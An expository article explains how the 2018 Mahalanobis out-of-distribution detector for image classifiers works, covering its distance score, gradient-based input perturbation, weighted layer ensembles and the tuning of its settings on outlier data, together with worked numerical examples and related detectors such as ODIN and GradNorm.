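# Input perturbation, layer ensembles and outlier tuning in the 2018 Mahalanobis detector

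## The detector and its distance score

The Mahalanobis detector recognises when a neural network has received an input unlike its training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* as an add-on to image classifiers that are already trained, so it needs no retraining. It uses a distance, named after the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, that measures how far an input lies from the training classes in units of the classes' own spread. The detector adds two refinements to this distance, a small gradient-based change to the input and a weighted combination of distances from several layers of the network. Both refinements have settings, which Lee and colleagues chose for their main results using samples from the same outlier datasets on which they then tested the detector, although they acknowledge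 that such samples may not be available in practice.

### Why a classifier needs a separate score

A classifier has a fixed list of labels and returns one of them for any input. A network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles will label a photograph of a house number as one of those ten. It would be better to abstain and pass the case to a person, and Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, give medical diagnosis as a setting where silent failure could do real harm. To decide when to abstain, the system needs a score that tends to be high for in-distribution (ID) data, which comes from the same source as the training set, and low for out-of-distribution (OOD) data, or outliers, which come from elsewhere. It then rejects any input that scores below a threshold.

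Most classifiers already produce a candidate score. Their last step, the softmax, exponentiates one raw output per class (a logit) and divides by the sum, so that the results are positive and add up to one. The largest of these values is the network's "confidence". Hendrycks and Gimpel used it as their baseline detector, and outliers do tend to get lower values than familiar inputs. But the exponential turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, which on its own would not suggest that the input was noise. Real digits scored higher still, so the baseline could separate most of the noise from them.

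Softmax confidence can also be high on an unfamiliar input because the softmax only compares the classes with one another. An input can score much higher for one class than for the rest while resembling none of them. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved an extreme version of this for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. Such a network is linear within each of finitely many regions of input space. An input multiplied by an ever larger constant eventually enters one region and stays there. For almost every starting direction, the gap between the top logit and the others then grows without limit, and the confidence tends to 100%.

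Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values are bounded. Their measurements on images are less dramatic but probably more relevant. A network they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, had a mean confidence of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers.

### Features, means and a shared covariance

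The network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers. Lee and colleagues use the last list before the logits, called the vector of final hidden features and written $f(x)$ for an input $x$. It has 512 entries in the ResNet they used.

The detector summarises the training set in this feature space. For each class $c$ it stores the class mean $\mu_c$, the average feature vector of the $N_c$ training images with that label. It also stores one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary around their class means and how they vary together:

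$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^\top .$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of training image $x_i$ and $N$ is the total number of training images. All classes share $\Sigma$, which is why it is called "tied". Because each image's class mean is subtracted first, $\Sigma$ describes the spread within classes, not the gaps between them.

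The Mahalanobis score of a new input is minus its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

Scores are never positive, and a score closer to zero means a more familiar input.

A case with two features shows what the inverse covariance does. Take a single class with its mean at the origin and a covariance matrix with 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first feature then has a standard deviation of 2, the second a standard deviation of 1, and they vary independently. Compare the points (4, 0) and (0, 3). In ordinary distance the second is closer to the mean, 3 units against 4. The squared Mahalanobis distances are

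$$\frac{4^2}{4} + \frac{0^2}{1} = 4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0^2}{4} + \frac{3^2}{1} = 9 ,$$

so the scores are −4 and −9, and the point that is nearer in ordinary distance is the more unusual one. It lies three standard deviations out, along a direction in which the class hardly varies, while the other lies only two out. If the class really is Gaussian, about 13.5% of its members sit at a squared distance of 4 or more, and about 1.1% at 9 or more.

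If we add a second class with its mean at (0, 4), the point (0, 3) is one standard deviation from that mean. Its score rises to −1, and it becomes the more familiar of the two points. Because the score is the maximum over classes, an input only needs to be close to one class to count as familiar.

Real covariance matrices are not diagonal, but the same arithmetic applies after a rotation. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, write the squared distance as a sum over the principal directions of $\Sigma$. Each term is the squared deviation along a direction divided by the variance $\lambda_i$ in that direction. A deviation that would add little to the score along a high-variance direction can therefore dominate it along a low-variance one. For one vision transformer in their study, most of the useful signal came from the low-variance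 directions.

The raw score has no natural scale, so it is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Averaged over the training images, the squared distance to an image's own class mean exactly equals the number of features, by the definition of $\Sigma$. In a 512-dimensional feature space, an ordinary image therefore scores around −500.

### The link to Gaussian discriminant analysis

This distance comes from Gaussian discriminant analysis, a classical classification method that models the features of each class as a multivariate normal distribution around $\mu_c$ and applies Bayes' rule to get a probability for each label. If all classes share one covariance matrix, the quadratic term $f(x)^\top\Sigma^{-1}f(x)$ is the same for every class and cancels. This leaves a softmax over linear functions of the features, with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and a bias of $-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$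 plus the log of the class's prior probability. Lee and colleagues infer that a network trained with a softmax "might also" have Gaussian features of this kind. If they do, $M(x)$ is, up to a constant and a factor of two, the log of the probability density under the nearest class. The inference is at best suggestive, because other feature distributions also lead to a softmax. $M(x)$ also includes the quadratic term that the softmax omits, and this term grows as an input moves away from all the classes together.

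As evidence for the assumption, Lee and colleagues classified test images by nearest Mahalanobis distance and compared the accuracy with that of the original softmax. The two accuracies were within about half a percentage point of each other in five of six combinations of network and dataset. The exception was a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 77.64% to 74.01%. Picking the nearest class compares distances among classes, so the same quadratic term cancels again. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the absolute distance, which a detector needs, behaves as a Gaussian model predicts.

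Later work suggests that features often do not fit the shared-covariance Gaussian that the score assumes. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the score can depend strongly on the length of the feature vector, so that outliers with short vectors go undetected. Rescaling every vector to length one brought the features closer to the shared-covariance Gaussian and improved detection. Janiak and colleagues still count Mahalanobis scores among the strong baselines, but report that the same formula works well on some pretrained networks and fails on others.

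*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) still defines the Mahalanobis score this way, and *MahaVar* (2026) builds a new detector from the same distance on the last hidden layer. This version, without either refinement from 2018, can be called the plain final-layer score.

### Two measures of detection

By convention, ID inputs are the "positives", so the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of outliers that it flags. Moving the threshold to raise one rate tends to lower the other, so a TNR means little without the TPR at which it was measured.

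The true negative rate (TNR) at 95% true positive rate (TPR) is the share of outliers that score below a threshold that 95% of in-distribution test inputs pass. Some papers report the complement, the false positive rate at 95% TPR, which is the share of outliers that pass the threshold.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores as more familiar than a random outlier. Random scoring gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

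AUROC and TNR at 95% TPR can give different impressions of the same detector. For softmax confidence on their CIFAR-10 network, with house numbers as outliers, Hein and colleagues report an AUROC of 85%, but at 95% TPR, 78.3% of the house numbers are accepted as ID, for a TNR of 21.7%. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas this TNR depends on how far the scores of the least familiar-looking 5% of ID images extend into the outliers' range.

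Neither measure depends on how rare outliers are. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are outliers, a detector with a TNR of 95% at 95% TPR catches 95 of them and raises 495 false alarms.

### ODIN and the fast gradient sign method

The main competitor in 2018 was ODIN, introduced in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017). ODIN divides the logits by a constant called the temperature, which softens the softmax. It also shifts each input by a small step that raises the top softmax score, then reads that score. Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and step size for each outlier dataset using 1,000 images held out from it, so tuning on outliers predates the Mahalanobis detector.

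The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) generates adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) compute the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input, keep only its sign, and shift every pixel by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. On CIFAR-10, one of their networks misclassified 87.15% of the altered images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Lee and colleagues used FGSM images both as attacks to detect and as substitutes for outliers when tuning the detector.

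### Networks and datasets

The 2018 experiments on outliers use two convolutional networks, a 100-layer DenseNet and a 34-layer ResNet. Layers in a DenseNet pass their outputs to all later layers of the same block, while shortcuts in a ResNet add a block's input to its output. Lee and colleagues trained each network on three datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of everyday objects, sorted into 10 and 100 classes respectively. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has 73,257 training and 26,032 test images of the ten digits.

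| Training set (in-distribution) | Outlier sets |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, TinyImageNet, LSUN |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN, TinyImageNet, LSUN |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet, LSUN |

TinyImageNet supplies 10,000 test images from 200 of the classes in ImageNet, a large photo collection, and LSUN supplies 10,000 photographs of ten kinds of scene. Liang and colleagues had prepared cropped and resized versions of both sets. Lee and colleagues used the resized versions, which shrink each whole picture to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of the training images. With two networks, there are eighteen pairings of a trained classifier with an outlier set.

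CIFAR-100 never appears as the outlier set for CIFAR-10, although the two contain very similar kinds of images. Liang and colleagues had found that detection tends to get harder as the outliers look more like the training data, so the eighteen pairings probably leave out some of the harder cases.

### What comes from training data and what needs tuning

The detector computes the class means and covariance matrix from the labelled training images, using the averages given above. This requires no tuning and no outliers. When the detector uses several layers, it computes separate means and a separate covariance matrix for each layer in the same way. The threshold for 95% TPR depends only on the scores of ID inputs. The plain final-layer score therefore needs outliers only for evaluation.

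The refinements add two quantities that cannot be computed by averaging over the training set. The noise magnitude $\varepsilon$ is the size of the step the detector applies to the input before scoring it, and the layer weights $\alpha$, one per layer, set how much each layer's score counts in the total. Lee and colleagues selected $\varepsilon$ from eleven candidate values, including zero, and fitted $\alpha$ by logistic regression, which learns to tell two labelled groups apart. The regression needs negative examples to compare with the ID images, and Lee and colleagues tried two kinds: images from the outlier dataset under test, and FGSM images made from the ID data.

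## How the input perturbation works

The input perturbation, which Lee and colleagues call input pre-processing, changes an image slightly before the detector scores it. The change is designed to raise the score, and the detector applies it to every image because the outliers are not known in advance. This helps detection when the scores of in-distribution images rise more than those of outliers.

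### A step towards the nearest class

The detector first runs the image $x$ through the network and finds the class $\hat c$ whose mean is closest. It then computes the gradient of the squared distance to that mean with respect to the pixels. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels the gradient has 3,072 entries, one for each pixel in each colour channel, and each entry gives the rate at which the squared distance grows as that value increases. The detector keeps only the signs of the entries and moves every pixel value by the same amount, the noise magnitude $\varepsilon$, in the direction that reduces the distance:

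$$\hat{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x M(x)\big) = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x \big(f(x)-\mu_{\hat c}\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\mu_{\hat c}\big)\Big).$$

Each pixel becomes brighter or darker by $\varepsilon$, whichever would reduce the distance. The network then processes the altered image $\hat x$, and the detector uses $M(\hat x)$ in place of $M(x)$. The detector recomputes the nearest class for $\hat x$, although a small step usually doesn't change it.

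The perturbation step leaves the network's weights, the class means and the covariance matrix unchanged. The predicted label need not change either, because, as Liang and colleagues point out for ODIN, the classifier can label the original image once the detector has accepted it. The threshold does have to change, because the step raises the scores of ID images too. A threshold for 95% TPR must therefore come from ID images that have gone through the same step.

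Of all the changes that move no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$, a step that uses only the signs of the gradient raises the score most, at least while the step is small enough for the gradient to remain accurate. Using only the signs also makes constant factors irrelevant. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis*, part of an open-source library of outlier detectors, halves the squared distance and averages it over a batch of images before taking the gradient, and neither operation affects the signs. The code can also divide the step by the standard deviation of each colour channel. Many networks receive pixel values that an earlier stage has already divided by this standard deviation, so the extra division lets $\varepsilon$ refer to the original pixel scale.

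Lee and colleagues call the change "noise", which is a little misleading because nothing about it is random. The same image always receives the same perturbation. One of the paper's conference reviewers objected to the word for this reason.

### How the step differs from an attack and from ODIN

The formula closely resembles the fast gradient sign method, an adversarial attack that moves an image away from its known label. The Mahalanobis step instead moves the image towards the class it already resembles most, so it needs no label. Lee and colleagues stress this contrast with adversarial attacks.

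The documentation of scio, a software library that includes the detector, calls the input perturbation an "adversarial perturbation". The name is partly apt, because an attacker trying to get an outlier past the detector would also change its pixels to raise its Mahalanobis score. The detector itself does this to every outlier it receives, and relies on the scores of in-distribution images rising more.

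ODIN takes a step of the same form, but its target is the softmax score of the predicted label, $S_{\hat y}(x;T)$, at temperature $T$:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(-\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\big).$$

The two minus signs cancel, so this step also moves the input toward a higher score. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) writes the step for an arbitrary score $S$, which covers both detectors.

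The choice of score still affects where the step moves the image. The gradient of the log-softmax is proportional to the gradient of the top logit minus the average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by the softmax probabilities. ODIN's step therefore raises the top logit relative to the others, which can happen while the image remains far from every class mean. The Mahalanobis step moves the image closer to one class mean, whether or not it also moves closer to the others.

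### Step sizes and computing cost

Lee and colleagues tried zero, five small values (0.0005, 0.001, 0.0014, 0.002 and 0.0024) and five larger ones (0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2) for $\varepsilon$. Including zero allows tuning to leave out the perturbation where it does harm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one level of an 8-bit image is about 0.0039, so the five smallest non-zero steps are less than one level and the largest is 51 levels, which a person could easily see. Liang and colleagues had searched a much narrower range for ODIN, 21 evenly spaced values from 0 to 0.004. The default in pytorch-ood is 0.002.

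Steps smaller than one pixel level can still matter because the network receives decimal numbers and thousands of tiny changes add up. Suppose that changing any one of the 3,072 input values by one unit would change the distance by 0.01. If every value moves by 0.002 in the direction that shortens the distance, the distance falls by $3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times 0.002$, or about 0.06.

The added computation is more of a concern. The plain final-layer score takes one forward pass through the network. The perturbed score takes a forward pass to measure the distance, a backward pass to get the gradient, and a second forward pass on the altered image. A backward pass to the pixels requires roughly as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the perturbation about triples the computation.

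The perturbation requires more computation when the detector uses more layers. In the pseudocode of Lee and colleagues, each layer has its own nearest class and gradient, and therefore its own altered copy of the image, though all layers share one value of $\varepsilon$. Followed literally, the procedure needs $2L$ forward and $L$ backward passes for $L$ layers. A single forward pass on the original image can supply the features of every layer, which reduces the total to $L+1$ forward and $L$ backward passes. With five layers, that is eleven passes, compared with one without the perturbation. Eleven full passes is an upper estimate of the computation, because the passes for an early layer can stop at that layer.

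A reviewer noted that the paper Lee and colleagues submitted did not discuss memory or computing requirements. The multi-layer version of the detector in pytorch-ood (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mmahalanobis*) does not support the perturbation, so users of that library can have either refinement but not both.

### When the step changes the ranking

For a small step, the rise in the score follows directly from the gradient. Each pixel contributes $\varepsilon$ times the absolute value of its gradient entry, because the step always has the helpful sign. Summing over the pixels gives

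$$M(\hat x) \approx M(x) + \varepsilon\,\big\lVert \nabla_x M(x)\big\rVert_1 ,$$

where the L1 norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. It would be natural to conclude that the perturbation helps whenever ID images have larger gradients than outliers. For the Mahalanobis score this is not quite right, because the gradient contains the distance itself:

$$\nabla_x M(x) = -2\,J(x)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\mu_{\hat c}\big).$$

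Here $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each feature changes with each pixel. The factor $f(x)-\mu_{\hat c}$ is the deviation from the class mean, so inputs far from the mean tend to have large gradients. Those inputs are disproportionately outliers.

Suppose the only feature is the value of a single pixel, with a class mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that $M(x) = -x^2$. A perturbation of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ moves a familiar input from $x=1$ to 0.9 and an outlier from $x=3$ to 2.9. The familiar input's score rises by 0.19, from −1 to −0.81, while the outlier's rises by 0.59, from −9 to −8.41. The outlier gains about three times as much but still has the lower score. Both inputs have moved 0.1 closer to the mean, so if the threshold is moved to match, the detector makes the same decisions as before.

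It is easier to see what is going on in terms of the distance $d(x)$, the square root of $-M(x)$. Since $M = -d^2$, the L1 norm of the gradient of $M$ equals $2\,d(x)\,s(x)$, where $s(x) = \lVert\nabla_x d(x)\rVert_1$ is the slope of the distance: how fast it falls when all the pixels move in the helpful direction. To first order,

$$d(\hat x) \approx d(x) - \varepsilon\, s(x).$$

If the slope of the distance with respect to the pixels were the same for every input, the step would subtract the same amount from every distance and the ranking would not change. This happens in the one-pixel illustration, where the slope is 1 everywhere. The perturbation can improve separation only if the slope is steeper for ID images than for outliers, at least among those near the threshold.

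In a second example, an ID input and an outlier are both at distance 1 and score −1, so the detector cannot tell them apart. Suppose the slope of the distance is 10 at the ID input and 2 at the outlier. A step of 0.02 shortens the first distance to 0.8 and the second to 0.96, so the scores become −0.64 and −0.92, and the ID input correctly scores higher. If we swap the slopes, the outlier scores −0.64 and the ID input −0.92, so the perturbation causes the detector to rank them in the wrong order.

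The step can also correct a wrong ranking. If the ID input with slope 10 had started at distance 1.1, slightly further out than the outlier, it would have scored −1.21 against the outlier's −1. After the step, it would score −0.81 against the outlier's −0.92. These inputs and slopes are invented; in a real network, the slopes depend on the image and can change during the step.

### What happens when the step is too large

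The first-order formula describes only small steps. Within each linear region of a ReLU network, the features change linearly with the pixels, just as the logits do. While the step stays within one region, and the nearest class does not change, the score after the step is exactly

$$M(\hat x) = M(x) + \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x M(x)\rVert_1 - \varepsilon^2 q, \qquad q = (Jv)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(Jv),$$

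with $v = \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x M(x))$. The last term is never positive in its effect on the score, because $q$ is a squared Mahalanobis length and cannot be negative. It is negligible for small $\varepsilon$ but grows with the square of the step. Beyond a certain point the image overshoots the class mean and starts to move away on the other side.

As the perturbation grows, steep inputs overshoot the class mean first. The table continues the second illustration, in which both inputs start at distance 1 from the class mean and a single feature responds linearly to the pixels.

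| Noise magnitude $\varepsilon$ | Score of ID input, slope 10 | Score of outlier, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.01 | −0.81 | −0.96 |
| 0.02 | −0.64 | −0.92 |
| 0.05 | −0.25 | −0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | −0.64 |
| 0.2 | −1.00 | −0.36 |

At a step of 0.1, the ID input sits on the class mean. At 0.2, it is as far from the mean as it began, but on the other side, and the outlier now looks more familiar. The order switches at a step of about 0.17. If the slopes were swapped, 0.2 would be the best value in the table and the small steps would all make detection worse. The best $\varepsilon$ depends on which group has the steeper slope and by how much, and the outliers' slopes can't be determined from ID images alone.

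Liang and colleagues saw a similar limit in their experiments with ODIN. Detection improved with a suitable $\varepsilon$ but deteriorated when $\varepsilon$ was very large. They suggest this was probably because the second-order and higher terms were no longer negligible.

### Evidence that ID images have steeper gradients

The case for the perturbation therefore rests on an empirical claim about gradients, and most of the direct evidence for it comes from ODIN. Liang and colleagues had found that raising the temperature improved detection, but that the benefit levelled off once $T$ exceeded about 100. They added the perturbation to get further, and explained it with a first-order expansion of the log-softmax:

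$$\log S_{\hat y}(\tilde x;T) = \log S_{\hat y}(x;T) + \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\rVert_1 + o(\varepsilon).$$

The symbol $o(\varepsilon)$ stands for terms that become negligible relative to $\varepsilon$ as the step shrinks. Liang and colleagues measured the gradient norm on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images tended to have larger norms than images from most of the outlier datasets. When they compared ID images and outliers with the same softmax score, the ID images again had larger norms on average, both at a temperature of 1,000 and at the ordinary temperature of 1. This second comparison is more convincing because, as with the two inputs at equal distance in the illustration above, only a difference in slope can separate the images.

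Liang and colleagues relate the finding to earlier work on adversarial examples, in which small changes to ID images often altered the softmax score considerably. They do not claim to have a full explanation, and leave a better understanding of these gradients to further research. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) repeats that the perturbation affects ID samples more, but adds that ODIN's temperature scaling generally improves separability more than the perturbation does.

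The result may not carry over to the Mahalanobis score. ODIN's gradient depends on differences between logits, which training has explicitly shaped. The Mahalanobis gradient passes through $\Sigma^{-1}$, which gives extra weight to directions in which the training classes hardly vary, and the classifier may make little use of some of those directions. Lee and colleagues justify the step by its effect on detection. A reviewer complained that the submission did not analyse why the step helps, and still wanted better justifications after reading the rebuttal.

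The detection results do provide indirect evidence. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the outlier set, the step raised the final-layer score's TNR at 95% TPR from 54.51% to 92.26%, with $\varepsilon$ tuned on SVHN images. Shifting every distance by the same amount would not have changed this figure, so the step must have affected the two datasets differently. This is most likely because the slopes differed, although an overshoot that happened to help detection could also explain the gain.

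Hsu and colleagues rely more heavily on ODIN's observation. They argue that an $\varepsilon$ which greatly raises ID scores should be sufficient to separate them from outliers, and use this to choose $\varepsilon$ without any outliers. For a squared distance, the argument also assumes that the score is less steep at outliers than at ID images. In the one-pixel illustration, the ID score rises but the ranking does not change, because the outlier moves closer by the same amount. The assumption may well hold for many datasets, but measurements on ID images cannot confirm it.

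In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, Huang, Geng and Li (2021) proposed GradNorm, a detector that uses the size of a gradient as its score, without perturbing the input. GradNorm computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution over the classes and the softmax output, then takes the norm of the divergence's gradient with respect to the network's weights. This norm tends to be larger for ID data. Huang and colleagues report that GradNorm reduced the average false positive rate at 95% TPR by up to 16.33% compared with the best previous method.

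Those gradients differ from the ones the perturbation uses, so the result may support the idea behind the perturbation less than it seems to. They may also carry less new information than one would expect from a gradient. For the weights of the last layer, the gradient is the product of the feature vector and the difference between the softmax output and the uniform distribution, both of which are already available from a forward pass. Its L1 norm is the product of their L1 norms, so it can be computed without a backward pass.

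*How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (2022) also analyzes the components of several gradient-based scores and compares the scores with simpler alternatives on image classification. The predicted class probabilities and the network's internal features were enough for state-of-the-art detection. The gradient-based scores often did worse than methods that need less computation and no backpropagation.

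These results weaken the general case that gradients carry special information about outliers. They are weaker evidence against the Mahalanobis perturbation, because its gradient is computed through every layer down to the pixels and does not split into two readily available factors. A direct test would repeat Liang and colleagues' comparison with the Mahalanobis distance in place of the softmax score. It would take ID images and outliers at the same distance and measure how steeply that distance changes as their pixels change.

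## How scores from several layers are combined

The final-layer score uses only the last hidden features, which training has shaped to separate the classes. Details that matter little for classification, such as fine texture or noise, may be largely gone by that layer, even if they would reveal that an image comes from a different source. The layer ensemble, which Lee and colleagues call a feature ensemble, also measures the Mahalanobis distance at earlier layers and takes a weighted sum of the scores. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the outlier set, the ensemble raised the TNR at 95% TPR from 54.51% to 91.45% without input perturbation.

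### One score per layer

Lee and colleagues take features at the end of each dense block in the DenseNet and each residual block in the ResNet. The output at such a point is a stack of grids called channels. Each channel holds the responses of one learned filter at every position in the image. The detector averages each channel over all its positions, so a layer with $F$ channels of height $H$ and width $W$ yields $F$ features:

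$$f_{\ell,k}(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} a_{\ell,k,i,j}(x), \qquad k = 1,\dots,F .$$

Here $a_{\ell,k,i,j}(x)$ is the response of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ in layer $\ell$.

Lee and colleagues average each channel over its positions to save computation. An early layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 positions outputs 65,536 numbers, so its covariance matrix would have about 4.3 billion entries. Averaging reduces this to 4,096. Without averaging, the matrix would also have no inverse, because CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, fewer than the number of features. The multi-layer detector in pytorch-ood averages channels in the same way and adds a millionth to each diagonal entry of the matrix as a further safeguard.

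Averaging keeps how strongly a filter responded overall but discards where in the image it responded. Filters in early layers mostly respond to edges, colours and fine patterns, so their averages roughly describe an image's texture and can be nearly the same for pictures of quite different objects.

The remaining steps are the same as at the final layer, with separate class means and a separate covariance matrix for each layer $\ell$. They give one score per layer, $M_\ell(x)$. In early layers, the class means are usually close together compared with the spread around them, so it matters little which one is nearest. An early-layer score therefore mostly measures how typical the image is of the training set as a whole.

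### Why the layers need different weights

The simplest way to combine the scores is to add them. pytorch-ood does this by default, with a weight of 1 for every layer. But layers with more features have scores that vary more, so they dominate the sum.

If a layer's $d$ features are Gaussian, the squared distance of an ID image from its own class mean has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. In the 34-layer ResNet, the number of channels rises from 64 in the early blocks to 512 in the last ones. The average squared distance would therefore rise from 64, with a standard deviation of about 11.3, to 512, with a standard deviation of 32.

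An outlier's squared distance might be three standard deviations above average at the small layer and exactly average at the large one. At the small layer, the distance is then about 98 instead of 64, an excess of 34. If the two distances vary independently, their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{128+1024}$, which is also about 34, so the outlier is only 1.0 standard deviation above average in the plain sum. If we first divide each distance by its own standard deviation, the excess is 3 and the standard deviation of the sum is $\sqrt 2$, so the outlier is about 2.1 standard deviations above average.

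| How the two distances are combined | Outlier 3 deviations out at the 64-feature layer only | Outlier 3 deviations out at the 512-feature layer only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Each divided by its standard deviation | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 64-feature layer alone | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| 512-feature layer alone | 0.0 | 3.0 |

For both sums, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average distance. The plain sum would therefore miss the first outlier, while the rescaled sum would flag it.

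Rescaling needs only in-distribution data, but it isn't always the best choice. If every outlier differed from the training data at the small layer alone, the large layer would add only random variation, and the detector would work best without it. The best weights depend on the outliers, which is why Lee and colleagues fit the weights to examples.

### The logistic regression

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability. In this case it estimates the probability that an image is in-distribution:

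$$p(\text{ID}\mid x) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)\Big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} .$$

The function $\sigma$, called the sigmoid, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $b$ is a constant. Lee and colleagues label the ID images as positive and the comparison images as negative; in the main experiments the negatives come from the outlier dataset under test. The fit looks for the $b$ and $\alpha$ that make these labels most probable, which means maximising

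$$\sum_{x \text{ positive}} \log p(\text{ID}\mid x) \;+\; \sum_{x \text{ negative}} \log\big(1-p(\text{ID}\mid x)\big).$$

Raising $M_\ell$ by one unit multiplies the odds that the image is in-distribution by $e^{\alpha_\ell}$. The weights can therefore make up for differences in scale between layers. A weight of 0.1 on the 512-feature layer changes the log-odds by 3.2 for each standard deviation of the score, while the same weight on the 64-feature layer changes them by 1.1. A larger weight on the 64-feature layer would make the two changes equal.

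Once the regression is fitted, the detector can use the sum $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$ alone as its score. Adding $b$ and applying the sigmoid do not change the order of the images, so AUROC and TNR at 95% TPR stay the same. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number also preserves the order, so the weights affect both metrics only through their signs and relative sizes.

The code released with the paper, *deep Mahalanobis detector*, computes the layer scores in one script and fits the regression in another. Fitting the regression is quick because it needs only a few numbers per image, but it has to be repeated for each candidate noise magnitude $\varepsilon$, since a different perturbation produces different layer scores.

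Running a regression on layer-wise scores comes from Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), who used it in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* to detect adversarial images. Their score, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), uses the distances from an input to its nearest neighbours to estimate how many dimensions the data occupy near that input. Lee and colleagues replaced LID with the Mahalanobis distance and kept the fitting procedure, nested cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the examples so that those used to choose a setting are separate from those used to check it.

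Lee and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis detector did better than LID on adversarial images in most cases. With the CIFAR-10 ResNet, its AUROC on images made with the Carlini–Wagner attack was 95.84%, against 82.23% for LID. With the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, LID was slightly ahead on DeepFool images, at 85.14% against 83.41%. Both methods combine several layers by regression, so the layer ensemble alone can't explain the Mahalanobis detector's advantage. The input perturbation might explain part of it, since only the Mahalanobis detector used one.

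### Which layers detect which outliers

Before combining the layers, Lee and colleagues measured how well each block of the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 could detect outliers by itself. They report that early blocks often did better than the final features on TinyImageNet, LSUN and DeepFool images. DeepFool is an attack that looks for a change to an image just large enough to switch its predicted label. The overall trends on the ResNet were similar.

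Lee and colleagues do not list SVHN among the cases where the early blocks did well. On their conference poster, the vertical axes start at an AUROC of 60% for TinyImageNet and LSUN, but at 30% for SVHN and DeepFool. This suggests that at least one block did much worse on the latter two sets, possibly worse than chance.

A distance-based score can easily have an AUROC below 50% when there are many features. At a layer with 64 features, a typical ID image scores around −64. An outlier that matched the class mean exactly would score 0, and so would look more familiar than practically any training image. An image with unremarkable texture could score close to 0 at an early layer.

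Models that estimate the probability of an image directly from its pixels have a similar problem. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) lists AUROCs of 8.3% for two such models, PixelCNN++ and Glow, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with SVHN as the outliers. Both models nearly always assign a higher probability to a house number than to a real CIFAR-10 image. Early-layer Mahalanobis scores may have the same weakness on SVHN, though the comparison is indirect.

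### Resizing artefacts in LSUN and TinyImageNet

The early blocks may succeed on TinyImageNet and LSUN mainly because of how the images were resized. Tack and colleagues found that the resized versions from the ODIN project, which Lee and colleagues used, contain artificial noise from a faulty resizing operation. They argue that a detector can recognise such images from simple pixel statistics, without relying on what the images show.

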